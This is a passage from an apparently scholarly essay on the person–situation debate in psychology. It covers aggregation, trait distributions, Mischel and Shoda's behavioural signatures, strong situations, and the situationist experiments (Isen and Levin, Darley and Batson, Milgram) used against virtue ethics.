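An employer who watches a pupil take thirty tests can therefore predict the pupil's average on the next thirty very well, but can predict the thirty-first test hardly better than after watching ten. Past a certain point, the uncertainty comes from the act itself, and learning more about the pupil cannot remove it.

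Seymour Epstein made aggregation central to the debate in 1979 with four studies that measured the same people on many days, using their own ratings, other people's ratings and directly recorded behaviour. Measurements from single days correlated weakly with each other, but averages became steadily more reliable as he included more days. Diener and Larsen note that he showed this for several kinds of response. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts such a result. If single days correlate at .25, the averages of two separate fortnights will correlate at about .82. Epstein also found that personality questionnaires, which had done badly at predicting single acts, could predict behaviour averaged over enough occasions.

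In 1983, J. Philippe Rushton and two colleagues applied the idea to the 1920s data. Hartshorne and May's individual tests of service correlated with one another at only about .20, no better than the result for honesty. But children's combined scores on five of the tests correlated at .61 with their reputation for generosity among teachers and classmates. By the same arithmetic as before, one test alone would have correlated with reputation at only about .37. So the children did differ in a way that other people could see, and Hartshorne and May's emphasis on pairs of single tests had made the difference look smaller than it was.

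The reanalysis is limited evidence for a global trait. Teachers and classmates knew the children mainly at school, where the children also took many of the tests, and a child's general popularity may have affected her reputation for generosity. The figures also concern service, so they do not show that a child's average honesty would have predicted her reputation equally well.

### Which acts go into the average

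The Spearman–Brown formula applies to any set of tests, so the meaning of a high correlation depends on what the tests have in common. If a researcher averages each pupil's copying over ten spelling tests and compares this with the pupil's average over ten more, a high correlation shows stability. To show cross-situational consistency, the researcher has to compare an average over some kinds of situation with an average over other kinds. Epstein mostly averaged over days, and a person's days resemble one another, so his results are better evidence that people's conduct is stable than that it would carry over to unfamiliar circumstances.

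Mischel and Philip Peake repeatedly observed how conscientious and friendly college students were over a semester, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. They had undergraduates from the same college suggest what to observe, so that the behaviour would matter to the students. Students behaved much the same from one occasion to the next in the same kind of situation. But Mischel reports that a student who was more conscientious than most in one kind of situation could be less conscientious than most in another. Averaging over occasions does not remove this inconsistency, because it isn't due to chance.

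A high correlation between averages over many tests is also a poor measure of how strong a trait is. With enough tests, the formula gives a correlation close to 1 whenever the correlation between single tests is above zero. Cheating on the two Hungarian dice tasks correlated at only .04, but averages over a hundred such tasks would correlate at about .81. That would be good evidence that the pupils differed in some lasting way, but it would not make their past behaviour any more useful for predicting a single roll.

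Many outcomes that people care about are already averages. Funder cites a survey in which some kinds of employment test correlated with job performance at .41 on average, and uses this to defend .40 as a realistic and useful level of prediction. But a supervisor's rating of performance sums up months of work, so the same tests would presumably be worse at predicting whether someone will be late on a particular day.

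### A trait as a spread of behaviour

An average doesn't show how much a person varies. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, William Fleeson includes this variation by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A state has the same content as a trait but lasts only a short time. For example, someone can be in an extraverted state for the ten minutes she spends telling a story. Over a few weeks, her states form a distribution, with some levels of extraversion common and others rare. Her trait is the whole distribution, and its centre is how extraverted she typically is.

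Fleeson observed such distributions by giving people handheld computers to carry in their daily lives for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rated from 1 to 7 how well their current behaviour fitted each of five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. These traits are a version of the "Big Five", which many personality psychologists use to summarise how people differ.

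Fleeson found that the typical person's behaviour varied more from one moment to another than people's averages differed from each other. It varied about as much as their emotions did. Yet people's average ratings for one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages for another.

A person's behaviour can vary widely from moment to moment and still have a stable weekly average, because most of the variation cancels when many reports are averaged. Suppose that only a quarter of the variance in momentary behaviour is between people, so that behaviour at any two moments correlates at .25, and that each person makes five reports a day. Averages from two different weeks, each based on 35 reports, should then correlate at about .92.

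Fleeson and Funder disagree about what a correlation of .30 implies for the most talkative guest at a party. Funder expects her to be the most talkative person in a queue too, while Fleeson thinks she is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If talkativeness follows a bell curve and the correlation is .30, the most talkative of twenty guests will on average be about half a standard deviation above the mean in the other setting, so she will probably talk more than most people there but will seldom talk the most.

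In other measurements, too, most variation is within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in Big Five states lies between people. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure from writing in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They took three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 Reddit users and scored them on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Between 72 and 74 per cent of the variance was within users.

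That figure may be less reliable than its closeness to the others suggests, because the share within users includes measurement error as well as real change, and the measurement was indirect. Harry and colleagues extracted features from each post in two ways, one based on dictionaries of emotional and other words and one based on a language model. They then had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as though it had written the post. Scores from the two methods on the same scale correlated at only .06 on average, so a user who seemed anxious by one method was hardly more likely than anyone else to seem anxious by the other.

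Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods agreed much better on the shape of a post's whole profile, with an average correlation of .71. But some scales usually produce higher scores than others, whoever the author is, so two profiles can correlate without containing much information about the individual. Harry and colleagues also argue that noise would not have produced such similar results for all 26 scales. Yet one might equally expect real traits to differ in how much they vary, and the near-identical results for gambling, openness and tradition could come from a shared feature of the scoring. The Reddit figure is compatible with Fleeson's picture but adds little evidence for it.

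It is less certain whether these distributions describe virtues as well as they describe extraversion. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* applies Fleeson's approach to traits with moral content and notes that psychologists still debate what an average of momentary states measures. Most such data are also self-ratings, so some of the stability may be in how people see themselves.

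### One decisive act

Fleeson concluded that situationists are right about single moments and trait psychologists are right about averages. This describes the data fairly and explains why both camps could point to solid evidence. Which prediction is more useful depends on what a person needs to know. Funder thinks that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean over the long run, as when they choose a roommate or an employee. But a person who wants to know whether her business partner will empty their joint account needs to predict a single act.

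Averages help less in predicting a single act than their high correlations suggest. If single acts correlate with one another at .23, even a perfectly known average correlates with a person's next act at only .48. When half of people choose a given outcome, predictions based on that average would be right about 74 per cent of the time. This is much better than a coin toss, but a business partner's many years of honesty would still leave a good deal of doubt about the partner's next act.

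Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a defendant committed a particular act. In the United States, Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of a person's earlier acts to prove that she acted in character on a particular occasion. According to *An Aggregation Theory of Character Evidence*, courts often depart from the rule, with the result that verdicts are unpredictable and rest on behavior that is not at issue in the case. The low correlation between single acts supports the rule, since one earlier theft is weak evidence of another. It is a weaker reason to exclude a long record, although even a long record cannot take a prediction above the limit in the table.

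Doris supports the point with cases where one act matters more than all the others. Parents who leave their children with a babysitter want to know that he won't hurt them that evening, and his high average for kindness is little comfort if it allows for an exception. A single betrayal can also show that a friend was not loyal. Doris grants that a mathematics test needs many items, but denies that virtue can be measured by an overall score in the same way.

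Defenders of aggregation have answered with a simulation. They gave each of 10,000 imaginary people an average level of compassion and had each perform 25,000 acts, with a correlation of only .20 between the average and any one act. The less compassionate half of the population committed 18 of the 21 least compassionate acts, out of 250 million in all, and the most compassionate 15 per cent committed none. Even when the correlation is weak, therefore, people with different averages can differ quite sharply in how likely they are to commit extreme acts.

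The separation is less reassuring for ordinary wrongdoing. Under the same assumptions, someone two standard deviations above average in compassion would do something among the unkindest 1% of acts about once in 370 acts, and someone equally far below average would do so about once in 40. Parents should certainly prefer the first person as a babysitter. But that person would still act that badly about three times in a thousand acts, which is hard to reconcile with the dependability that Doris thinks a virtue requires.

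A more serious weakness is that the simulation treats every act as a random draw from a single bell curve, so a very compassionate person is by construction the least likely to commit the worst acts. Real people may fail in particular situations, and averaging hides these failures. Mischel imagines two men who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies his subordinates and is friendly to his superiors, and the other does the reverse. Someone about to work for one of these men needs to know which kind he is, but can't tell from his average.

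The same thing can happen with honesty. Suppose two cashiers each act honestly in 95 per cent of their employer's checks. The first lapses now and then in all sorts of situations, while the second is dishonest only when she is alone with the till, as she is during one check in twenty. If the employer gives them both night shifts, which they work alone, the first will steal occasionally and the second will steal every night. Checking both a thousand more times in the same mix of situations would make their averages more precise but would not tell them apart.

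## Stable patterns in how a person varies

The second cashier steals if she is alone with the till, and otherwise she doesn't. Mischel thought that much of people's apparent inconsistency follows rules like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to character, he complained in 1973 that readers had "widely misunderstood" his 1968 book to mean that individual differences are unimportant. The complaint seems to have had little effect. Decades later, Mischel recalls, a student told him that a state licensing examination in psychology had listed him as the correct answer to a question asking which psychologist does not believe in personality.

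Walter Mischel used the term "behavioural signature" for a person's lasting pattern of acting one way in one situation and another way in a different one. Averages of a person's behaviour leave out these patterns, just as knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles doesn't explain why its weather changes from day to day.

### From a situation to an act

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, set out an account of what produces these signatures. They describe a personality as a network of thoughts and feelings, the cognitive-affective personality system, made up of five kinds of unit:

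- **encodings**, the categories in which a person places herself, other people and events, such as "insult" or "joke"
- **expectancies and beliefs**, including what she thinks an action will lead to and whether she thinks she can carry it out
- **feelings**, including bodily reactions such as a racing heart
- **goals and values**
- **competencies and plans**, meaning what she knows how to do and how she controls herself

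A person first notices some features of a situation and overlooks others. She then classifies what she has noticed, which activates some beliefs, feelings and goals and suppresses others. The active ones affect one another until they set off a plan, and she acts. Her action may change the situation, which gives her something new to react to.

In Mischel and Shoda's example, a patient waits for medical test results. He notices signs of bad news and sees the situation as a threat to his health, which makes him anxious. The anxiety makes him look for more such signs, which strengthens his impression of a threat. He comes to believe that he can't control what happens and expects the worst, and this belief and the anxiety together trigger the defences he has learned. Many of these events happen at the same time. Another patient in the same waiting room might never see the wait as a threat, and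 so might read a magazine.

People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. The connections stay much the same from one situation to the next, though different units are active in each. Suppose a woman becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. She will be more irritable than he is in an office where colleagues rarely chat, and less irritable than he is in a sociable one. Their overall irritability may be equal, and neither of them changes when they move between the offices.

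To test whether such a network could produce signatures, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people on a computer, differing only in their connections, and exposed each to 15 situations. Most of the simulated people had stable patterns, with an average correlation of .66 between runs, although the figure depends on how much randomness the programmer includes. They also differed in their average level of behaviour, even though the program contained no unit for a general disposition. A lasting difference in averages, like those that Epstein and Fleeson measured, therefore doesn't prove that people carry different amounts of some single quality. But a simulation can show only that such a network is possible, and the evidence that real people have signatures comes mostly from a summer camp.

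### Watching children at a summer camp

The camp was a residential treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Shoda, Mischel and their colleague Jack Wright studied campers aged seven to thirteen. Over six weeks, observers unobtrusively recorded an average of 167 hours of behaviour per child.

The researchers first had to decide what to count as a situation. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers in full, and noted the conditions that people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations that occurred often and that an observer could recognise. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased, provoked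 or threatened the camper, an adult warned him, or an adult punished him with "time out" from the group's activity. In the two pleasant ones, another child approached him in a friendly way or an adult praised him.

Nearly every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so this general tendency does not distinguish one child from another. The researchers removed it by standardising the scores within each situation, so a boy scores +1 for teasing if his aggression when teased is one standard deviation above the camp average. His five scores form a profile of when he is more or less aggressive than other campers.

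If aggression depended only on how much of a trait a boy had, his five scores would differ only by chance, and the ups and downs in his profile would not recur. To test this, the researchers split each child's encounters into two separate samples, drew up a profile from each, and correlated the two. The table gives the average correlations.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
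|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

All the averages in the middle column are significantly above zero, so some of the variation between situations was not chance. In the right-hand column, the averages for whining and for friendly or helpful talk are not significantly above zero. The results for verbal aggression and compliance are the most striking, because those profiles were as stable across the three unpleasant situations as across all five. A child who reacted badly to warnings did not necessarily react badly to teasing, and such differences tended to last.

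Each of these correlations compares one child's five scores with the same child's five later scores, whereas those in earlier sections compared many people on two measures. With so few points, chance alone often produces a fairly high correlation. If the profiles were entirely random, about one child in five would still match or exceed Child 28's .49, but only about one in fifty would match or exceed Child 9's .89. The case for signatures therefore depends on the averages over all the children, and a single child's profile needs a lot of observation before anyone should rely on it.

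The profiles also seem less stable than people's average levels. The correlation of .47 is between scores that each summarise repeated encounters, yet Fleeson's weekly averages correlated at around .9. Part of the gap may arise because dividing a child's behaviour among five situations leaves fewer observations in each. It is unclear how far the results apply to people who are not in treatment for aggression, and they do not concern honesty.

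Mischel and Shoda found some evidence of stable patterns in the records of 63 college students whom Mischel and Peake had observed for conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious kept their rank across situations no better than the others did. But their profiles correlated at nearly .5 on average, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable at all. People who insist they have a consistent character may be noticing something real, although it isn't the kind of consistency Hartshorne and May were looking for.

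### Two children with the same average

*Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure published by Macmillan, shows two campers who were about equally aggressive overall but in very different situations. The next table exaggerates the contrast with invented scores for two children, Max and Nina. Zero is the camp average for each situation.

| | Max, first half | Max, second half | Nina, first half | Nina, second half |
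|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult warns | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Adult gives time out | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Child teases | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Child approaches | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adult praises | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, Max and Nina are each exactly as aggressive as the typical camper. A counsellor who relied on these averages would predict typical behaviour from both children in every situation, and would be right about teasing in the first half of the summer but wrong about almost everything else.

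Their profiles are much more informative. Max's profiles from the two halves of the summer correlate at .80, and Nina's at .60. A counsellor who had studied their profiles from the first half would know to be careful about how she warned Max, and to watch Nina when other children came over to play.

Max is more aggressive than Nina when an adult warns them, but less aggressive when another child approaches. In a camp with many such children, the correlation between aggression in one situation and aggression in another would be low or even negative, however many observations the researchers made. Mischel and Shoda conclude that stable signatures limit rank-order consistency. Personality could therefore have produced some of the low correlations that seemed to be evidence against it. How many is uncertain, because noisy measurement also produces low correlations, and Hartshorne and May did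 not record enough about each child to distinguish the effects of noise from those of personality.

The real Child 9 resembled Max. His verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above the camp average when an adult warned him, but below average when another child approached him in a friendly way. Child 28 was at his most aggressive when another child approached him in a friendly way, and not especially aggressive when an adult warned him.

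### What a situation means to the person in it

Newcomb, and Hartshorne and May, had mostly defined situations by place and activity, such as mealtimes, arithmetic tests and the playground. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal features and contrast them with psychological features, which matter to the person and set off her thoughts and feelings. The same psychological feature can occur in very different places. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man thinks he is being criticised both at the bowling alley and at the office, and defends himself in the same way. People can also interpret the same event differently. An adolescent who has milk spilled on him in the cafeteria queue may take it as an accident or as teasing.

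Predictions based on nominal features can fail even when the person has not changed. Suppose Max answers an adult's warning with an insult 40 per cent of the time, and is insulting in only 5 per cent of his other encounters. His woodwork instructor is strict, and eight out of ten encounters there are warnings. Max is then insulting in 33 per cent of his encounters at woodwork (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5), and an observer who records behaviour by place will conclude that woodwork makes him more insulting. In the third week, a relaxed instructor takes over, only one encounter in ten is a warning, and the rate falls to 8.5 per cent. The strict instructor has moved to the swimming pool, where Max has always been pleasant, and Max begins insulting people there. An observer who had recorded his reactions to warnings could have predicted both changes, even without having seen him at the pool with a strict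 instructor.

Researchers can also use psychological features to group people who share a signature. Mischel describes people who are unusually sensitive to rejection. If a partner pays attention to someone else, they tend to read it as a sign of abandonment and become angry or controlling, and their anger may eventually drive the partner away. Yet they may be no more hostile than other people on average, and at times they are exceptionally caring. Someone who had seen only their caring side, or knew only how hostile they are on average, would have little warning of how they behave when they feel neglected.

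Finding out what a situation means to a person is harder than recording where she is. Explaining her behaviour by that meaning also risks circularity. If a girl is honest with her teacher but lies to her coach, a defender of signatures can always say that the two situations meant different things to her, and then no conduct could count as inconsistent. The camp researchers avoided this by fixing the five situations in advance and using the same five for every child, but this meant they could study only features that mattered to campers in general. Jokes about his glasses might particularly upset one boy, but they were counted only as teasing. Mischel and Shoda also accept that prediction is limited because a person's mood and thoughts are never quite the same twice, even in the same office with the same colleague.

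### Strong and weak situations

The table of camp results has no five-situation figure for physical aggression because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, which left practically no differences between children to measure. Psychologists would call this a strong situation, where strength is how far a situation pushes everyone towards the same conduct. For example, cautious and daring drivers both stop at a red light, but at an amber light the cautious ones brake and the daring ones speed up.

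In 1973 Mischel argued that a situation is powerful when it leads everyone to interpret events in the same way, leads them to expect the same response to be appropriate, gives them enough incentive to respond that way, and requires skills they all have. These four conditions correspond closely to the units of the later theory. When people's encodings, expectations, goals and competencies are alike, they will act alike even if their networks are very different. When a situation is ambiguous, people have to work out for themselves what is happening and how to respond, so traits should show most where cues are weak.

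Psychologists have long accepted the strong situation hypothesis, often without much testing. Cooper and Withey (2009) call it conventional wisdom. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) write that many studies support it in general, but that its intuitive appeal may have discouraged researchers from examining situational strength in its own right.

The idea combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that people's behaviour varies less in strong situations. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) tested this by pooling 301 results from 25,670 participants in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by keeping her money but the group does best if everyone contributes. Earlier work had been inconclusive, but they found that cooperation varied less in strong situations than in weak ones.

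The other claim, that traits predict behaviour less well in strong situations, doesn't follow automatically. Suppose that Cleo, Ben and Ana each have £10 and give £2, £5 and £8 to a shared fund in private. In public they give £8, £8.50 and £9. The differences are now a sixth as large, but a questionnaire that perfectly predicted the private gifts would also perfectly predict the public ones. Prediction gets worse only if chance influences, such as a miscounted coin, do not shrink as much as the differences between people, or if those differences vanish, as they do when the teacher stands at the desk.

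Direct evidence is mixed on whether traits predict behaviour better in weak situations. In 2009 Meyer and two colleagues found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations with weak cues about how to behave. But Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler reported in 2017 that the strength of the situation did not change how well narcissism predicted self-promotion. The effect may depend on the trait, or on what makes the situation strong. A clear instruction and a heavy penalty both push people towards the same conduct, but someone who doesn't care about penalties will respond only to the instruction.

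A cashier's honesty in front of a security camera is poor evidence of her character. But if she steals in front of the camera, her employer learns a great deal about her, because hardly anyone else would do that.

### Common sense in technical language

In 1999 the psychologist John Johnson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, was "surprised and somewhat depressed" by his colleagues' enthusiasm for the cognitive-affective personality system (CAPS). He complained that psychologists had relabelled familiar desires, beliefs and abilities in the jargon of the day, though he did not think the theory was wrong. In *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?*, the philosopher Miller (2016) similarly argues that the theory redescribes platitudes of everyday psychology in technical language and supports them with evidence.

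The objection is fair as applied to the list of units. Novelists and parents have long known that one child hits back when teased and another runs away, and that the difference lies in what each wants and fears. The objection is weaker against the camp results. No one could have predicted from common sense whether a child's profile of aggression would recur with a correlation of .47 or .05, and the usual practice of treating variation around an average as error implied a correlation of zero. Even if the results only confirm a platitude, they are worth having because the field had assumed the opposite.

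The theory mostly lacks predictions made in advance. Almost any profile is compatible with some network of beliefs and feelings, so a psychologist who has already seen a child's behaviour can describe a network to fit it. A harder test would be to measure a person's beliefs, goals and associations, then predict her signature in situations where nobody has observed her. Mischel suggested in 2004 that computer models of individuals might eventually make this possible, but he presented it as a direction for research.

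Philosophers have a different reason to be cautious about the theory, which leaves room for character traits but does not show that most people have virtues. Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow have used it to defend virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating a character trait as a cluster of connected beliefs, desires and feelings that concern one part of morality. Such a cluster could be global, just as a man who is afraid of rats will react to one in his bedroom, at the office or beside a swimming pool. It could equally be active in only a narrow range of situations, and the theory does not settle which is more common. Even a global cluster need not be a virtue, since cruelty could have the same structure as kindness. The encyclopedia concludes that Harman and Doris could accept much of the theory and still argue that most people lack the traditional virtues.

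A person's signature can be perfectly stable and thoroughly bad. The second cashier's employer could use hers to predict every theft, and could prevent them all by never leaving her alone with the till, but that would not make her more honest.

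## The situationist argument against virtues

Harman and Doris use the low correlations between the honesty tests of the 1920s in their case against the traditional virtues, but they rely much more on a few experiments in which small changes in circumstances seemed to determine whether ordinary people were kind, indifferent or cruel.

### The steps of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument into a stage about psychology and a stage about ethics. With the premises written out, it runs roughly as follows:

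1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people acting accordingly.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices as global traits.
4. Virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition relies on such traits.
5. So virtue ethics in that tradition is in trouble.

The dispute in the first stage is about cross-situational consistency, since both philosophers accept that a person tends to act similarly when the same kind of situation recurs.

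In step 3, Harman and Doris conclude that the evidence justifies believing that most people are *not* virtuous. This is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that nobody has ever been compassionate or cruel, which Doris does not make and no set of experiments could establish. Harman and Doris also accept a weaker claim, that the experiments give no reason to think most people virtuous. A critic can rebut step 3 just by showing that the experiments were poor tests of virtue, but rebutting the weaker claim would take evidence that most people are virtuous, which is much harder to produce.

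Harman has not always kept to the middle position. Kupperman quotes him as writing in 1999 that what a person of a given character will do is "pretty much what anyone else will do in exactly that situation". In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), Harman came close to the weaker claim, writing only that social psychology should undermine people's confidence that character traits obviously exist.

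Both philosophers concentrate on compassion, partly because psychologists have studied helping so much. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Doris cites a count of more than 1,000 studies of helping and altruism between 1962 and 1982. He also chose compassion because it requires little of people. They may fail to act courageously because courage is hard, but asking a man slumped in a doorway whether he is all right takes almost no effort. Doris suspects other virtues would fare no better, though he admits this is "a rather extended speculation".

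### The experiments

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone at a shopping plaza for some callers and left the slot empty for others. As each caller walked away, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers. Of the 25 who found nothing, one helped, and several of the others stepped on the papers. Isen and Levin thought that finding a dime had put people in a good mood, which made them more helpful.

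In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson published a study of students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student filled in questionnaires in one building and then walked to another to give a short talk. The experimenters told some students that they were a little early, some that they were on time and some that they were late. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in distress. The man got help from 63 per cent of the early students, 45 per cent of those on time and 10 per cent of the late ones, some of whom stepped over him.

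Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had Columbia University students fill in forms while a woman worked behind a curtain. The students then heard a recording of a crash and her cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent offered help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger whom the experimenters had told to ignore the noise. When two genuine participants who did not know each other waited together, at least one helped in 40 per cent of pairs, so the woman was less likely to get help when two people could hear her than when one could. If each had been as likely to help as a person alone, at least one would have helped in 91 per cent of pairs (1 − 0.3²).

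Stanley Milgram's experimenter told each participant to punish another man's wrong answers with electric shocks that rose in steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the participant heard the man scream, complain about his heart, demand his release and finally fall silent. In the fifth version of the experiment, 26 of 40 participants, or 65 per cent, continued to the last switch.

### Why it matters that the influence is trivial

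Doris finds the experiments disturbing because the pressures were so slight compared with the failures. The late seminarians risked keeping someone waiting for a few minutes. Milgram's experimenter was insistent but polite, and threatened no punishment. By contrast, people were already known to do terrible things under torture, and Aristotle granted that some pressures exceed human endurance.

The problem for believers in virtue is therefore that even when people behaved well, their behaviour depended on morally irrelevant details. Nearly all the callers who found a dime helped a stranger with her papers, but a compassionate person is supposed to respond to another person's need, and a coin in a telephone has no bearing on that need. Milgram's obedient participants had the opposite fault, because they continued despite screams that were highly relevant to what they should do.

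Each participant faced only one version of a situation, so the experimenters never saw anyone act inconsistently. Doris acknowledges this and calls his argument indirect. He reasons that if situations affect helping so strongly and people meet many different situations, most people will help inconsistently.

The first part of this inference can be made more exact, because the difference between the rates of good behaviour in two situations is the smallest possible share of people whose behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose that callers who found a dime were no more compassionate beforehand than those who did not, as one would expect if chance decided who found one. Then about 88 per cent of callers in general would help after finding a dime, and about 4 per cent would help without one. Even if everyone who would help without a dime would also help after finding one, that leaves 84 per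 cent who would help only after finding one. The table gives this minimum share for each experiment, counting a Milgram participant as behaving better if he stopped before the maximum shock.

| What the experimenters varied | Behaved better in the first case | Behaved better in the second case | Smallest share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller finds a dime / finds nothing | 88% | 4% | 84% |
| Student hears the fall alone / beside a passive stranger | 70% | 7% | 63% |
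| Seminarian is early / late | 63% | 10% | 53% |
| Participant chooses the shocks himself / receives orders | 97% | 35% | 62% |

The groups were small, so the true rates could be quite different. If one of 25 callers helps, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. But if the figures are even roughly right, more than half of people would act well in one version of each situation and badly in the other.

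None of this counts against rank-order consistency, since the few callers who help without finding a dime may also be the most helpful people in every other situation.

Doris also argues that personality tests did badly at predicting who would help. Isen and Levin gave their callers no personality test, but Darley and Batson found little connection between seminarians' type of religious outlook and whether they helped. Latané and Darley found that measures of authoritarianism, manipulativeness and social responsibility did not predict who would help someone apparently having a seizure. These findings are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters were each trying to predict a single act. With 40 participants, a true correlation of .30 would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. Shalom Schwartz did report in a series of studies that people who tend to accept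 responsibility are more likely to help, although other researchers did not always confirm this.

### The dime and other small changes of mood

The effect in the dime experiment is suspiciously large for such a trivial cause. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who did not find one. This is a correlation of about .85, four times the typical effect of a situation in social psychology.

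According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dropped-papers experiment has also had replication problems. A sequel, *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, reported that people who found a dime were also more likely to post an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark (1976), in *Dimes and Helping*, repeated the letter experiment and found no such difference. Their result counts directly against the sequel, but only indirectly against the original experiment.

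Defenders of the dime result can point to many other studies in which a good mood made people more helpful. Robert Baron found that shoppers near a fragrant bakery or coffee shop were more likely to change a dollar for a stranger than those near a shop with no particular smell. These studies make it plausible that mood has some effect, but not that it raises helping from 4 per cent to 88 per cent, and the situationists need a large effect. If a dime raised the rate only from 40 to 50 per cent, it might change the behaviour of as few as a tenth of callers, and the rest could be thoroughly consistent.

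*A plague on both your houses* extends this doubt to all experiments in which a trivial and morally irrelevant influence outweighs personality. It argues that the most troubling of these results, such as the supposed finding that a subliminal hint of physical cold makes people socially colder, replicate poorly or not at all. A believer in virtue can explain why a person gives in to temptation, but not why she would turn unkind because of a stimulus she never noticed.

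### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

The finding that people are less likely to help when others are present has a much better record. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning calls it one of the most robust and reproduced effects in psychology. Manning also corrects the story that prompted much of the research, in which 38 witnesses supposedly watched or heard a woman's murder in New York and did nothing. Doris opens his 2002 chapter with that story, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

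Latané and Darley obtained a similar result when they blew artificial smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. The smoke eventually made it hard to see and unpleasant to breathe. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported it within four minutes. Only 10 per cent did so when they sat with two people who had been told to ignore it. The others coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened windows, but kept working.

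Critics object that laboratory emergencies are artificial. Richard Philpot and colleagues therefore examined 219 street-camera recordings of aggressive behaviour in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of cases, which counts strongly against the popular belief that city crowds do not intervene.

This evidence does much less to show that the typical bystander is compassionate. On average, 16.29 bystanders were present at each incident and 3.76 intervened, so about three-quarters did not. With that many people present, a victim can be very likely to get help even if each bystander is unlikely to act. If 16 bystanders decided independently, each with only a 14 per cent chance of intervening, at least one would step in about 91 per cent of the time. Some of those who held back presumably saw that others were already dealing with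 the trouble, so their inaction need not mean that they were callous.

The recordings also do not test the main situationist claim, because Philpot and colleagues did not compare how the same sort of person acts when alone and when beside a passive stranger. Doris claims only that helping depends heavily on circumstances, not that it is rare, and he cites staged emergencies in which nearly everyone helped.

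### Obedience and the mock prison

Milgram's result has also recurred in many places. Researchers found that 85 per cent of participants obeyed fully in Germany and 63 per cent in Jordan, and Milgram found that 65 per cent of women did, the same rate as among men. In a Dutch version without shocks, the experimenter told participants to unsettle a job applicant during a test by making 15 increasingly disparaging remarks, although the applicant would lose the job if he failed. Of the 24 participants, 22 made all 15 remarks.

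The more serious doubt is whether Milgram's participants believed that they were hurting anyone. D'Cruz (2024), reviewing Doris's 2022 book *Character Trouble*, describes Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of exit interviews from Yale's archives. In their sample, 72 per cent of the obedient participants said they had thought the learner was not being harmed. Only 11 per cent of those who defied the experimenter said this, so perhaps disbelief made people obey.

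Doris replies that the obedience may have come first, since someone who has just behaved badly has a motive to say that he never thought the shocks were real. Because the participants were interviewed afterwards, their answers cannot settle which explanation is right. But Doris also points out that participants trembled, stuttered and dug their nails into their flesh, which people do not usually do while playing along with a hoax. He also cites an experiment by Charles Sheridan and Richard King in which participants gave real shocks to a puppy that they could see and hear, and 77 per cent obeyed to the end. Finally, he argues that even a participant who thought there was only one chance in ten that the man was suffering should have stopped.

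It is harder to say how slight the pressure was. The philosopher Owen Flanagan remarked that the participants wanted to get out "but were not allowed out". Doris answers that the experimenter had no way to keep them there, and that his argument requires only that the pressure seem small compared with its effect. He points out that when Milgram described the experiment to people beforehand, they typically predicted that 1 or 2 per cent of participants would go to the maximum, and nobody expected to go beyond 300 volts themselves. D'Cruz thinks people should have been less surprised, because Milgram combined heavy social pressure with just enough doubt about the set-up to let participants excuse their behaviour. He does not consider such carefully engineered pressure trivial.

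The Stanford prison experiment is much weaker evidence. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues put 21 male students into a mock prison in a university basement, assigning them at random to be guards or prisoners. The guards humiliated the prisoners, five of whom had to leave early in acute distress, and the researchers ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can say which feature of the set-up caused the cruelty. Critics have argued that the guards were acting a part because they were paid to, and some want the study removed from psychology textbooks.

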